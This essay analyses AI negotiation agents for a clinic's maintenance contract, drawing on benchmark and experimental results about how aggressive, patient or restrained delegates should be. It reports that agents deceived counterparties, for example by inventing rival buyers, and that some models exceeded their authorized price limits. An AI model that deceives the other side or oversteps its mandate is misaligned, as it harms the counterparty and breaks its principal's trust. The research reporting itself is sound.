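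GPT-4o-mini closed only 52% of the feasible deals. The other twelve models closed at least 95%, but captured between 52% and 69% of the available surplus. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, which compromised quickly, closed the most deals (99.9%) and captured the least surplus of the twelve (52%). Claude Opus 4.6 captured the most (69%).

If Doubao and Opus captured the same shares of the clinic's range, Doubao would pay about $69 and Opus about $58. Doubao would get roughly $10 less measured surplus per negotiation than Opus but about $5 more true surplus. Doubao's price would be close to ideal only because the clinic's threshold is near the middle of the range. If care suffered only below $55, Opus would do better by the full $10.

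Doubao conceded quickly, but it stayed within its own limit in negotiations where no deal could benefit both sides. GLM-5.1 bargained hard when a deal was possible, yet sometimes went beyond its limit when none was. A clinic can therefore look for a delegate that concedes readily within the bargaining range but refuses any deal beyond its limit.

Zhang and colleagues also tested three simple rules that conceded a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to their own reservation price with each offer. The rule that conceded 1% captured 27% of the surplus, the 10% rule 29% and the 30% rule 39%. The rule that conceded fastest did best, so conceding less doesn't reliably produce a better price. This may be partly because the counterparty program's chance of accepting an offer depends in part on how quickly the agent has conceded. Conceding slowly might work better against a different program.

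Each model's style changed little across types of counterparty. Choosing a model with a moderate style might therefore be a more reliable way of muting than asking a tough one to be gentle, though the benchmark didn't test that.

The buyer's choice of model mattered much less in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, the best and worst buyers' average discounts differed by only 2.6 percentage points. When GPT-3.5 was the buyer, changing the seller moved the discount by up to 14.9 points. Those models were older, and none had been trained specifically to get low prices. Still, the result suggests that a clinic with an ordinary delegate may have less influence on the price than its supplier does.

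### What patience in the prompt does

A principal can also change how long its delegate will hold out. Liang and Xu studied this in 9,840 negotiations between AI buyers and sellers over the quantity and total payment in a supply contract. Only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, and each negotiation lasted up to ten rounds.

The prompts expressed patience as a discount factor. An agent with a factor of 0.9 values a deal one round later at 90% of its value now. Buyers kept 71% of the joint profit when they had a factor of 0.9 and sellers had 0.4, and buyers kept 40% when the factors were reversed. The theoretical benchmark predicted buyer shares of about 91% and 13%, so the models responded in the predicted direction but stayed closer to an even split.

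In the clinic's deal, those shares would mean prices of about $57 and $76. The patient delegate would save the clinic $18, but the clinic would lose nearly all of that to careless maintenance, so the true surplus would be about 24 in both cases.

When Liang and Xu attribute 90% of the variation in the buyer's share to patience, they mean 90% of the variation that their analysis explained. The four factors they analyzed (patience, the model's capability tier, the buyer's demand and who made the first offer) together explained only 15.4% of the variation across 1,998 agreements, with patience accounting for 13.8 percentage points.

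The 90% figure therefore means that patience mattered far more than the other three factors. A principal can't determine 90% of the outcome by setting its negotiator's patience, because most of the variation came from chance and from factors outside this analysis, such as which company made the model. When both sides used the same model, Alibaba's buyers kept 70% on average and OpenAI's kept 40%. The figure also depends on the values Liang and Xu chose, which made some buyers so impatient that they lost 60% of a deal's value by waiting one round.

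The seller also saw the buyer's number. A seller who knows that a buyer is desperate to finish can hold out for more, so the effect may be smaller when the buyer's mandate is private. Liang and Xu leave that case to future work.

In their section on configuration choices, Liang and Xu ask whether the discount factor in the agent's prompt should match how much the principal actually loses from delay. The two can differ because a round between AI agents takes seconds. Liang and Xu kept the counterparty's factor at 0.9, gave the agent a factor of 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4, and calculated what the result was worth to a principal whose true factor was 0.9.

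Sellers earned the most on average when the prompt gave the principal's true discount factor. This held for all nine models, but for buyers it held for only four. With the other five, buyers earned more when the prompt gave a lower discount factor, which made them less patient, and GPT-5-mini gained 234 payoff units at 0.7. A less aggressive negotiator can therefore do better even on the terms that the principal measures. Shorter negotiations may be part of the reason, since they averaged 3.1 rounds with a buyer at 0.7 and 3.4 with a buyer at 0.9. But at the principal's true discount factor, finishing 0.3 rounds sooner saves only about 3% of the deal's value, which is probably too little to explain the largest gains.

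Some of the gain may also be luck. For each situation, Liang and Xu picked the best of three settings after seeing the results, so the estimated gain could never be negative. Their statistical tests support the claim that the setting affects payoffs but don't establish which setting is best for a particular model. The best setting also changed with the cost of delay. When the principal's true discount factor was 0.7, seven of the nine seller models did best with a prompt that exaggerated their patience.

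### Asking for a tough or friendly agent

In interviews for Anthropic's Project Deal, people described the bargaining style they wanted in ordinary words. Claude read the interviews and identified the people who had asked for aggressive bargaining. The project produced 782 deals, 186 in which goods changed hands and the rest in three parallel runs.

In Anthropic's experiment, agents whose sellers told them to negotiate aggressively sold goods for about $6 more than other agents did, but those sellers had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic accounted for asking prices, the difference shrank to about $1 and was not statistically significant. Aggressive instructions also had no significant effect on whether an item sold. Buyers who gave aggressive instructions paid an estimated 56 cents more than others, but this difference was not significant either.

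Aggressive instructions may still be useful despite this result. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on buyers, calculated from the reported p-value of 0.78, runs from paying roughly $3 less to paying roughly $4 more. The average item cost $20, so the study could have missed a 15% discount. People also chose their own instructions, and those who wanted an aggressive agent may have differed in other ways.

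The effect of model quality was clearer. In two of the runs, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, while Opus sold it to the same person for $65. Opus agents got these better prices while also completing about two more deals per person.

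*Agentic Interactions* (2026), by Imas, Lee and Misra, reaches almost the opposite conclusion about prompts and models. Each participant wrote instructions for a buyer's agent and a seller's agent, which then haggled with other participants' agents over a used Toyota. The buyer could get a similar car from a dealer for $22,000, and the seller could trade this one in for $18,000. Everyone earned a bonus that rose with the surplus their agents captured.

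In this experiment, differences in prompt text explained about 63% of the variation in outcomes. Participants' measured traits, such as personality and demographics, explained about 17%, and better models made little difference. Human negotiators mostly split the surplus evenly, according to Bronevetsky's (2026) notes on a talk by Imas, also titled *Agentic Interactions*. The agents' results were, if anything, more spread out.

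Differences in the instructions help reconcile the two findings. Anthropic's employees gave one short interview and couldn't adjust their agents afterwards. Participants in the used-car experiment wrote a "strategic playbook" and could test it as often as they liked before submitting it. Bronevetsky's notes give a strict minimum or maximum price as an example of a bad prompt, and a detailed strategy as an example of a good one. A playbook can specify an opening offer and a schedule of concessions as well as a tone, so the 63% can't be attributed to tone alone.

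### Why numbers may matter more than tone

An instruction to "bargain hard" doesn't specify whether to open at $45 or $65, so the model has to choose its own offers. If it makes much the same offers as before in blunter language, the supplier has little reason to lower its price. The higher asking prices in Project Deal fit this explanation, though sellers may also have asked more because their goods were better.

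Liang and Xu tested the role of language more directly by running a version of their experiment in which agents could exchange only numerical offers and decisions to accept or reject. The buyer's average share changed little, and the share of negotiations that ended in agreement fell only from 98.9% to 96.4%. Results for some individual models did change. GPT-5-mini, for example, kept 42% as a buyer when it could write messages and 51% when it couldn't.

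*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 11,200 negotiations with eight models in seven games, with and without a simulated user whom the agent could consult and who had to approve the deal. Here too, a more ambitious opening offer was strongly associated with a higher payout across all the games and conditions. Agents with a user generally bargained more firmly and earned 13.7% more on average. That gain disappeared when the user sent only neutral messages such as "I'll leave it to you", and about half of it remained when the user took part only at the start. The content of the user's messages therefore seems to have mattered more than being watched.

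The gain was 36% in a simple game about the price of one good, but was not significant in two games where players divided several kinds of items they valued differently. In those games, an agent can also gain by finding trades that help both sides. Likewise, a mild delegate negotiating a maintenance contract may lose less surplus when it can also bargain over inspections and service logs than when only the price is open.

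When a user was present, agents were also about twice as likely to mislead the other side or otherwise misbehave towards it, for instance by threatening to turn to buyers who didn't exist. This misconduct wasn't correlated with payouts, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the clinic could forbid its delegate from making false claims, leave its offers unchanged, and not end up paying much more.

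Tone can still strongly affect whether a deal happens. In *Deal Me Maybe*, Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026) assigned emotions to AI buyers and sellers of 350 consumer products. Angry buyers reached agreement in only 0.39% of negotiations. Happy buyers did so in 29%, the highest rate of any emotion, but got worse prices than fearful ones. The warm agents in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition also closed more deals. A clinic that changes its AI delegate's mood to make it push less hard on price could therefore unintentionally change how often it gets a contract.

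### Which kinds of muting have experiments tested?

The differences between agents are large in some studies and close to zero in others. Scaled to the clinic's price, the gap is about $24 between GPT-5.4 and the price-trained buyer, about $18 between the patience settings, and about $10 among competent models in TERMS-Bench. Each study used different counterparties, so the ranking of these gaps could change in a direct comparison.

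There is more evidence on instructing AI negotiators to be less aggressive than on other ways of restraining them. Requests for a negotiating style had no clear effect on price in Project Deal, while detailed playbooks and announced patience had large effects. "Don't be too aggressive" is therefore a weak instruction for a clinic that wants a milder delegate. The delegate might be just as likely to push the price down to $50, while the clinic believes it has dealt with the problem.

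Evidence on thresholds is mostly indirect. The buyers that Zhu and colleagues tested seemed to treat their budgets partly as targets, but a larger budget also changes which deals are possible. SovereignNegotiation-Bench gives its agents thresholds, but it checks whether they stay within their authority. None of these experiments randomly assigned some buyers to stop at a given price and others to keep pushing, and compared their results against the same sellers. TERMS-Bench would suit such a test well because its counterparty follows a fixed program whose reservation price the researchers know.

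None of these studies trained a competent negotiator to push less hard. Liu and colleagues trained a model to push harder, and their untrained model can't serve as the less aggressive comparison because it also broke its budget and lost deals. A closer test would train the same model again with a reward that stops rising once the price reaches a target. If the new buyer still closed about 92% of possible deals but no longer pushed for less than the target, the difference in price between it and the original trained buyer would show how much surplus a competent buyer loses by pushing less hard. The researchers would have to check that the buyer actually stopped at the target, because the capped reward wouldn't penalize it for seeking a lower price.

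## When is muting better than measuring more or dividing the work?

To decide whether to use a milder buyer, the clinic needs to know not only how much surplus that buyer gives up, but also how much care the clinic loses as the price falls, and whether it could protect that care another way while its delegate keeps pushing for the lowest price.

### The break-even point

Suppose the clinic loses care worth k dollars for each dollar the price falls below $70. In the example so far, k has been 1.5. A delegate that gets the price down to $50 earns the clinic a measured surplus of 50 but causes 20k of damage, so the true surplus is 50 − 20k. A delegate with a $70 target leaves a true surplus of 30. The target is therefore better only if k is greater than 1. This holds however far below $70 the supplier would have gone, because each further dollar off the price saves the clinic $1 and loses it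 care worth k dollars.

| Care lost per dollar below $70 (k) | True surplus at $50 | True surplus at $70 | Higher price that is only as good as $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 42.8 | 30 | none |
| 1 | 30 | 30 | $70 |
| 1.2 | 26 | 30 | $74 |
| 1.5 | 20 | 30 | $80 |
| 2 | 10 | 30 | $90 |

The last column is 50 + 20k. When k is 1.5, any target from $70 up to $80 beats the delegate that reaches $50, but when k is 1.2, the clinic can overshoot $70 by only $4. The first row uses the estimate from the Zurich experiment by Fehr and colleagues, at which muting would cost the clinic almost $13 per contract.

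The ranking of actual models also depends on k. Liu and colleagues found that the untrained model kept 24% of the range, GPT-5.4 kept 44% and the price-trained buyer kept 84%. With k at 1.5, those shares gave the clinic a true surplus per closed deal of about 14, 26 and 20, respectively. The trained buyer would be the best of the three if k were below about 1.2 and the worst if k were above about 1.8. DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning kept 33%, which would mean a price of about $80 and a tie with the trained buyer at a k of 1.5. These comparisons still rest on an assumed loss of care.

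### Scoring more of the deal

If the clinic could include care in the delegate's score, it could let the delegate bargain as hard as possible. Some buyers do this with a scoring auction, which awards the contract to the supplier with the best combination of price and quality. Asker and Cantillon, in *Procurement when Price and Quality Matter*, cite Yeon-Koo Che's result that a scoring auction is the best a buyer can do if a single number captures what each supplier privately knows about its costs. The clinic can't use one to secure care, because the contract has to specify the quality and the clinic has no way to specify care.

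Measuring part of the damage may achieve nothing. Suppose the clinic's breakdown log captures half of the damage, and the clinic subtracts that half from the delegate's score. Below $70, each dollar off the price then adds $1 to the score and subtracts 75 cents, so a delegate that maximizes its score still pushes the price down to $50. If the log captures a share m of the damage, the delegate stops at $70 only if m × k exceeds 1. With k at 1.5, the log must capture more than two thirds of the damage. The clinic could count the logged damage double, but then the delegate would gain by signing a contract that let the supplier decide what counts as a breakdown.

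Records of breakdowns can also help the clinic choose or train its next delegate. A firm with repair records for hundreds of contracts could use the price and the supplier's history to predict the damage, then subtract that prediction from the score. If the prediction were accurate, the delegate would stop at $70 without a target, and muting would be unnecessary.

### Keeping the score unpredictable

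Examiners keep their questions secret so that students study the whole syllabus. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, analyse when an employer should keep rewards secret for the same reason. In their model, an employee has two measurable tasks and finds one easier, but the employer doesn't know which. The employer tosses a coin to decide which task will earn the higher rate, and the employee has to choose her effort on each task before she learns the result.

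An employee who dislikes risk enough will work on both tasks, because she would earn little if she neglected one and the coin favoured it. Suppose the harder task takes her 1.5 times as much effort per unit, and a coin toss decides which task pays $2 per unit and which pays nothing. The paper's formulas imply that she does 0.44 units of the easier task and 0.24 of the harder one if her risk aversion is 1, and 0.38 and 0.28 if it is 2. If it is below about 0.25, she drops the harder task.

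A delegate that maximizes its expected score behaves like the employee who doesn't mind risk. It values a coin toss between two scores the same as their average, so secrecy has no benefit. A designer could make the delegate cautious by scoring it on the square root of its surplus, but under the Nash solution that would raise the clinic's price by $10.

Ederer and colleagues show that an employer with many tasks to monitor can save money by measuring and rewarding a random selection of them. The clinic could likewise check maintenance under one contract in ten and subtract ten times any damage it finds from the delegate's score for that contract. A $50 contract would then score 50 − 30 = 20 on average and a $70 contract would score 30, so the delegate would choose the $70 contract.

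This could fail with GRPO, the training method Liu and colleagues used, because it rescales the rewards within each group of attempts. Suppose the developer investigated every attempt in one group out of ten. The other nine groups would push the model towards $50 at full strength. The rescaling would cancel the larger penalty in the tenth, so that group would push back no harder than each of the others.

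### Requirements and limits on what the delegate can trade

A minimum quality requirement is easier to use than a score, because the clinic only has to check whether the supplier has met it. For example, the mandate could rule out any contract without four visits a year by a certified technician. If this prevented half of the damage, k would fall from 1.5 to 0.75, and the clinic's true surplus would be 35 at $50, compared with 30 at $70. The log that measured half of the damage left the clinic with 20. With the requirement in place, the clinic should drop the target and let the delegate push for a lower price. In this example, a requirement makes muting unnecessary if it prevents more than a third of the damage.

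A requirement fails if the supplier meets it and cuts corners elsewhere, for instance by sending a certified technician who rushes all four visits. Meeting the requirement also costs the supplier money, which may raise the price below which care starts to suffer.

The clinic could also have its delegate settle and lock every other term before discussing the price. The delegate then couldn't get a discount by giving up a visit, but it would miss some useful trades. If a monthly report costs the supplier $6 and is worth $2 to the clinic, both would gain by dropping it in return for a $4 discount.

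Locking the terms works best when the price can't affect quality afterwards. If the clinic is buying a scanner already in a warehouse, it gets the same scanner at any price, so it has no reason to mute its delegate. But if it is buying maintenance, the supplier knows the price before deciding how much care to take.

The clinic can limit which terms the delegate may trade away instead of locking all of them. Holmstrom and Milgrom analyse similar limits on employees' private activities at work. They assume that an employer can ban an activity, such as personal phone calls, more easily than it can limit the time spent on it. Whether the employer should ban the activity depends on how strongly it rewards work.

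Suppose an hour of an employee's work is worth $40 to her firm. If she earns $24 for each extra hour, she might spend 54 minutes a day on calls that are worth $37.80 to her and cost the firm $36 of work. She and the firm are together better off if it allows the calls. If she earns only $12 for each extra hour, she might spend 72 minutes on calls that are worth $43.20 to her and cost $48 of work, so the firm should ban them. Weak rewards therefore go with strict rules, which is how Holmstrom and Milgrom explain the rigidity of bureaucracies.

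Strict rules have another advantage with an AI delegate. A smaller reward doesn't change what a maximizer chooses, but a ban removes the option.

The clinic might let its delegate trade only the payment date, the notice period and the length of the contract. A list of permitted trades is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because a delegate that is only forbidden to reduce the number of visits might still let the supplier postpone them indefinitely. These limits make muting unnecessary if the only danger is that the delegate will trade away something written in the contract, but they don't help if the supplier responds to a low price by taking less care.

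### Separate agents for price and quality

Holmstrom and Milgrom also conclude that when two equally able employees divide many small tasks, one should do the tasks that are easiest to measure, for strong rewards, and the other the rest, for weaker rewards. For the clinic's purchasing manager, the earlier formula gave a reward of 29 cents per dollar saved when vetting was as valuable as haggling. If a colleague on a fixed wage did the vetting, the manager's reward could rise to 50 cents. But Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that an employer can't always separate quality from output.

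The clinic could have one AI agent vet suppliers and draw up a shortlist, and another negotiate prices with the suppliers on it. The push for a low price then wouldn't affect the vetting, as long as the clinic didn't judge the vetting agent on price or let the other agent overrule it. If suppliers differed in quality but the price didn't affect how carefully each one worked, dividing the tasks this way would make muting unnecessary.

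In the maintenance deal, however, even a supplier with excellent references takes less care at $50. The vetting agent would need the power to reject prices that are too low, and it would have to know which prices those are, but the clinic doesn't know that. If both agents use the same model, they may also make the same mistakes.

### Human approval

A person who reviews each deal may recognise a bad one even if they couldn't have written a rule against it in advance. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, tested how much surplus people lose by keeping this kind of control. In groups of three, 243 people traded coloured chips that had a different value for each player. Everyone played three games, each with a different form of help from the same AI model:

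- An adviser recommended a move, which the player could change.
- A coach commented on the move the player had planned.
- A delegate made the move itself, and the player couldn't veto it.

Players could also choose to act without help on any turn.

Afterwards, 44% of players said they would prefer to use the adviser again, and 19% preferred the delegate. Yet groups with the delegate did best, capturing about 8 percentage points more of the possible surplus than the 54% captured by groups without AI in an earlier study. Groups with the adviser gained less than one point. The delegate's advantage was statistically significant before correcting for testing three kinds of help (p = 0.033), but not after (p = 0.10).

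Zhu, Thain and colleagues attribute the difference to a "human filter". Players changed 29% of the trades the adviser recommended, more often making them smaller than larger. But completed trades that began with the adviser's help produced almost as much joint surplus as the delegate's (3.20 against 3.29). The gap was wider for trades players proposed without help, which produced 3.11 in games with the delegate and 2.68 in games with the adviser. Changes to the AI's proposals therefore can't explain the whole difference. Waiting for the AI also took about 11 of the 60 seconds in each turn, which left players with an adviser less time to think.

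The experiment measured only the value of the chips, so it shows how much human control might reduce gains on a measured term, but not what unmeasured benefits it might protect. The paper suggests that people's more cautious trades help to build trust, but the games were too short to test this.

Approval is most useful to the clinic if the reviewer knows something that isn't in the contract, for example, that the supplier's best technicians have just left. A reviewer who is judged on savings will probably approve the $50 contract.

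Reviews also cost money. Suppose each one costs $2, and the reviewer turns every $50 deal into a $70 deal, which is worth $10 more to the clinic. They then pay for themselves only if more than a fifth of the deals would otherwise have closed at $50. Zhu, Thain and colleagues propose holding each deal briefly, then letting it go ahead unless the user objects. This takes less effort, but users may stop checking. A clinic that signs three contracts a year might be able to rely on a knowledgeable reviewer instead of muting its delegate, but a firm that signs thousands probably can't.

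### Choosing a target when the damage is unknown

If none of these remedies brings k below 1, the clinic still needs a target. In *Optimal Procurement with Quality Concerns* (2022), Lopomo, Persico and Villa analyse a similar choice for the floor-price auction that Kellogg Insight describes. If several suppliers bid the floor price, the buyer picks one at random.

In their example, two suppliers each have a cost, c, that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The work of a supplier with cost c is worth 4c − 2c² to the buyer, so cheaper suppliers do worse work. With a floor price of f, the buyer's expected surplus is

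1/3 + f³·(1 − f)/3.

The surplus is highest, at 0.37, with a floor of 0.75. It is 0.33 both without a floor and with a floor of 1, which ends price competition completely. *Optimal Procurement Design* (Zhang, 2025) likewise finds that restricting bids is best for the buyer under fairly mild conditions when quality may stay uncertain until long after the contract is in force. An earlier version of the paper mentions that making take-it-or-leave-it offers to one supplier after another can also beat a standard auction. A delegate could easily do this with a $70 offer.

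Lopomo and colleagues also show how a buyer could use past contracts to set the floor. For Italian government auctions, they had estimates of bidders' costs and records of the winners' delays and cost overruns. They didn't estimate how strongly low costs were linked to poor work, so they tried a range of assumptions. With no link, the best auction had no effective floor. With a fairly weak link, the best floor raised the government's surplus by about 2.5% over an ordinary auction, and with the strongest link, by 15%.

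Their main model assumes that the price doesn't affect how well a given supplier works. The floor helps in that model because it makes the cheapest suppliers less likely to win. But the clinic needs to know how the same supplier's work changes as the price falls.

Past deals can help answer that if prices differed for reasons unrelated to the supplier, such as a change of purchasing manager. A better method is to give the delegate a random target price for each contract and record the cost of breakdowns. Suppose this cost has a standard deviation of $30. The clinic would need about 140 contracts at $50 and another 140 at $70 for an 80% chance of distinguishing a k of 1.5 from a k of 1. Comparing $60 with $70 would take about 560 contracts at each price. A single clinic doesn't sign that many, but a large hospital chain or a vendor with many clients might.

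Without such data, the clinic has to guess the price at which care starts to suffer. Each dollar by which its target is too high costs it $1. Each dollar by which the target is too low costs it k − 1. Let P be the chance that the target is already too high. At the best target, the expected cost of adding another dollar equals the expected benefit:

P = (1 − P)·(k − 1), so P = (k − 1)/k.

For example, suppose the clinic thinks care is equally likely to start suffering at any price from $60 to $80. Its best target is then about $67 if k is 1.5, $70 if k is 2 and $73 if k is 3.

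If the clinic doesn't know k either, it can use the probability-weighted average of the values it considers possible, as long as k is unrelated to the price at which care starts to suffer. This average may be far from the most likely value. Suppose there is a 90% chance that k is 0.36, as in the Zurich experiment, and a 10% chance that it is 10, because poor maintenance could injure a patient. The average is about 1.3, so the clinic should set a target of about $65, even though there is a 90% chance that a hard bargainer would serve it better.
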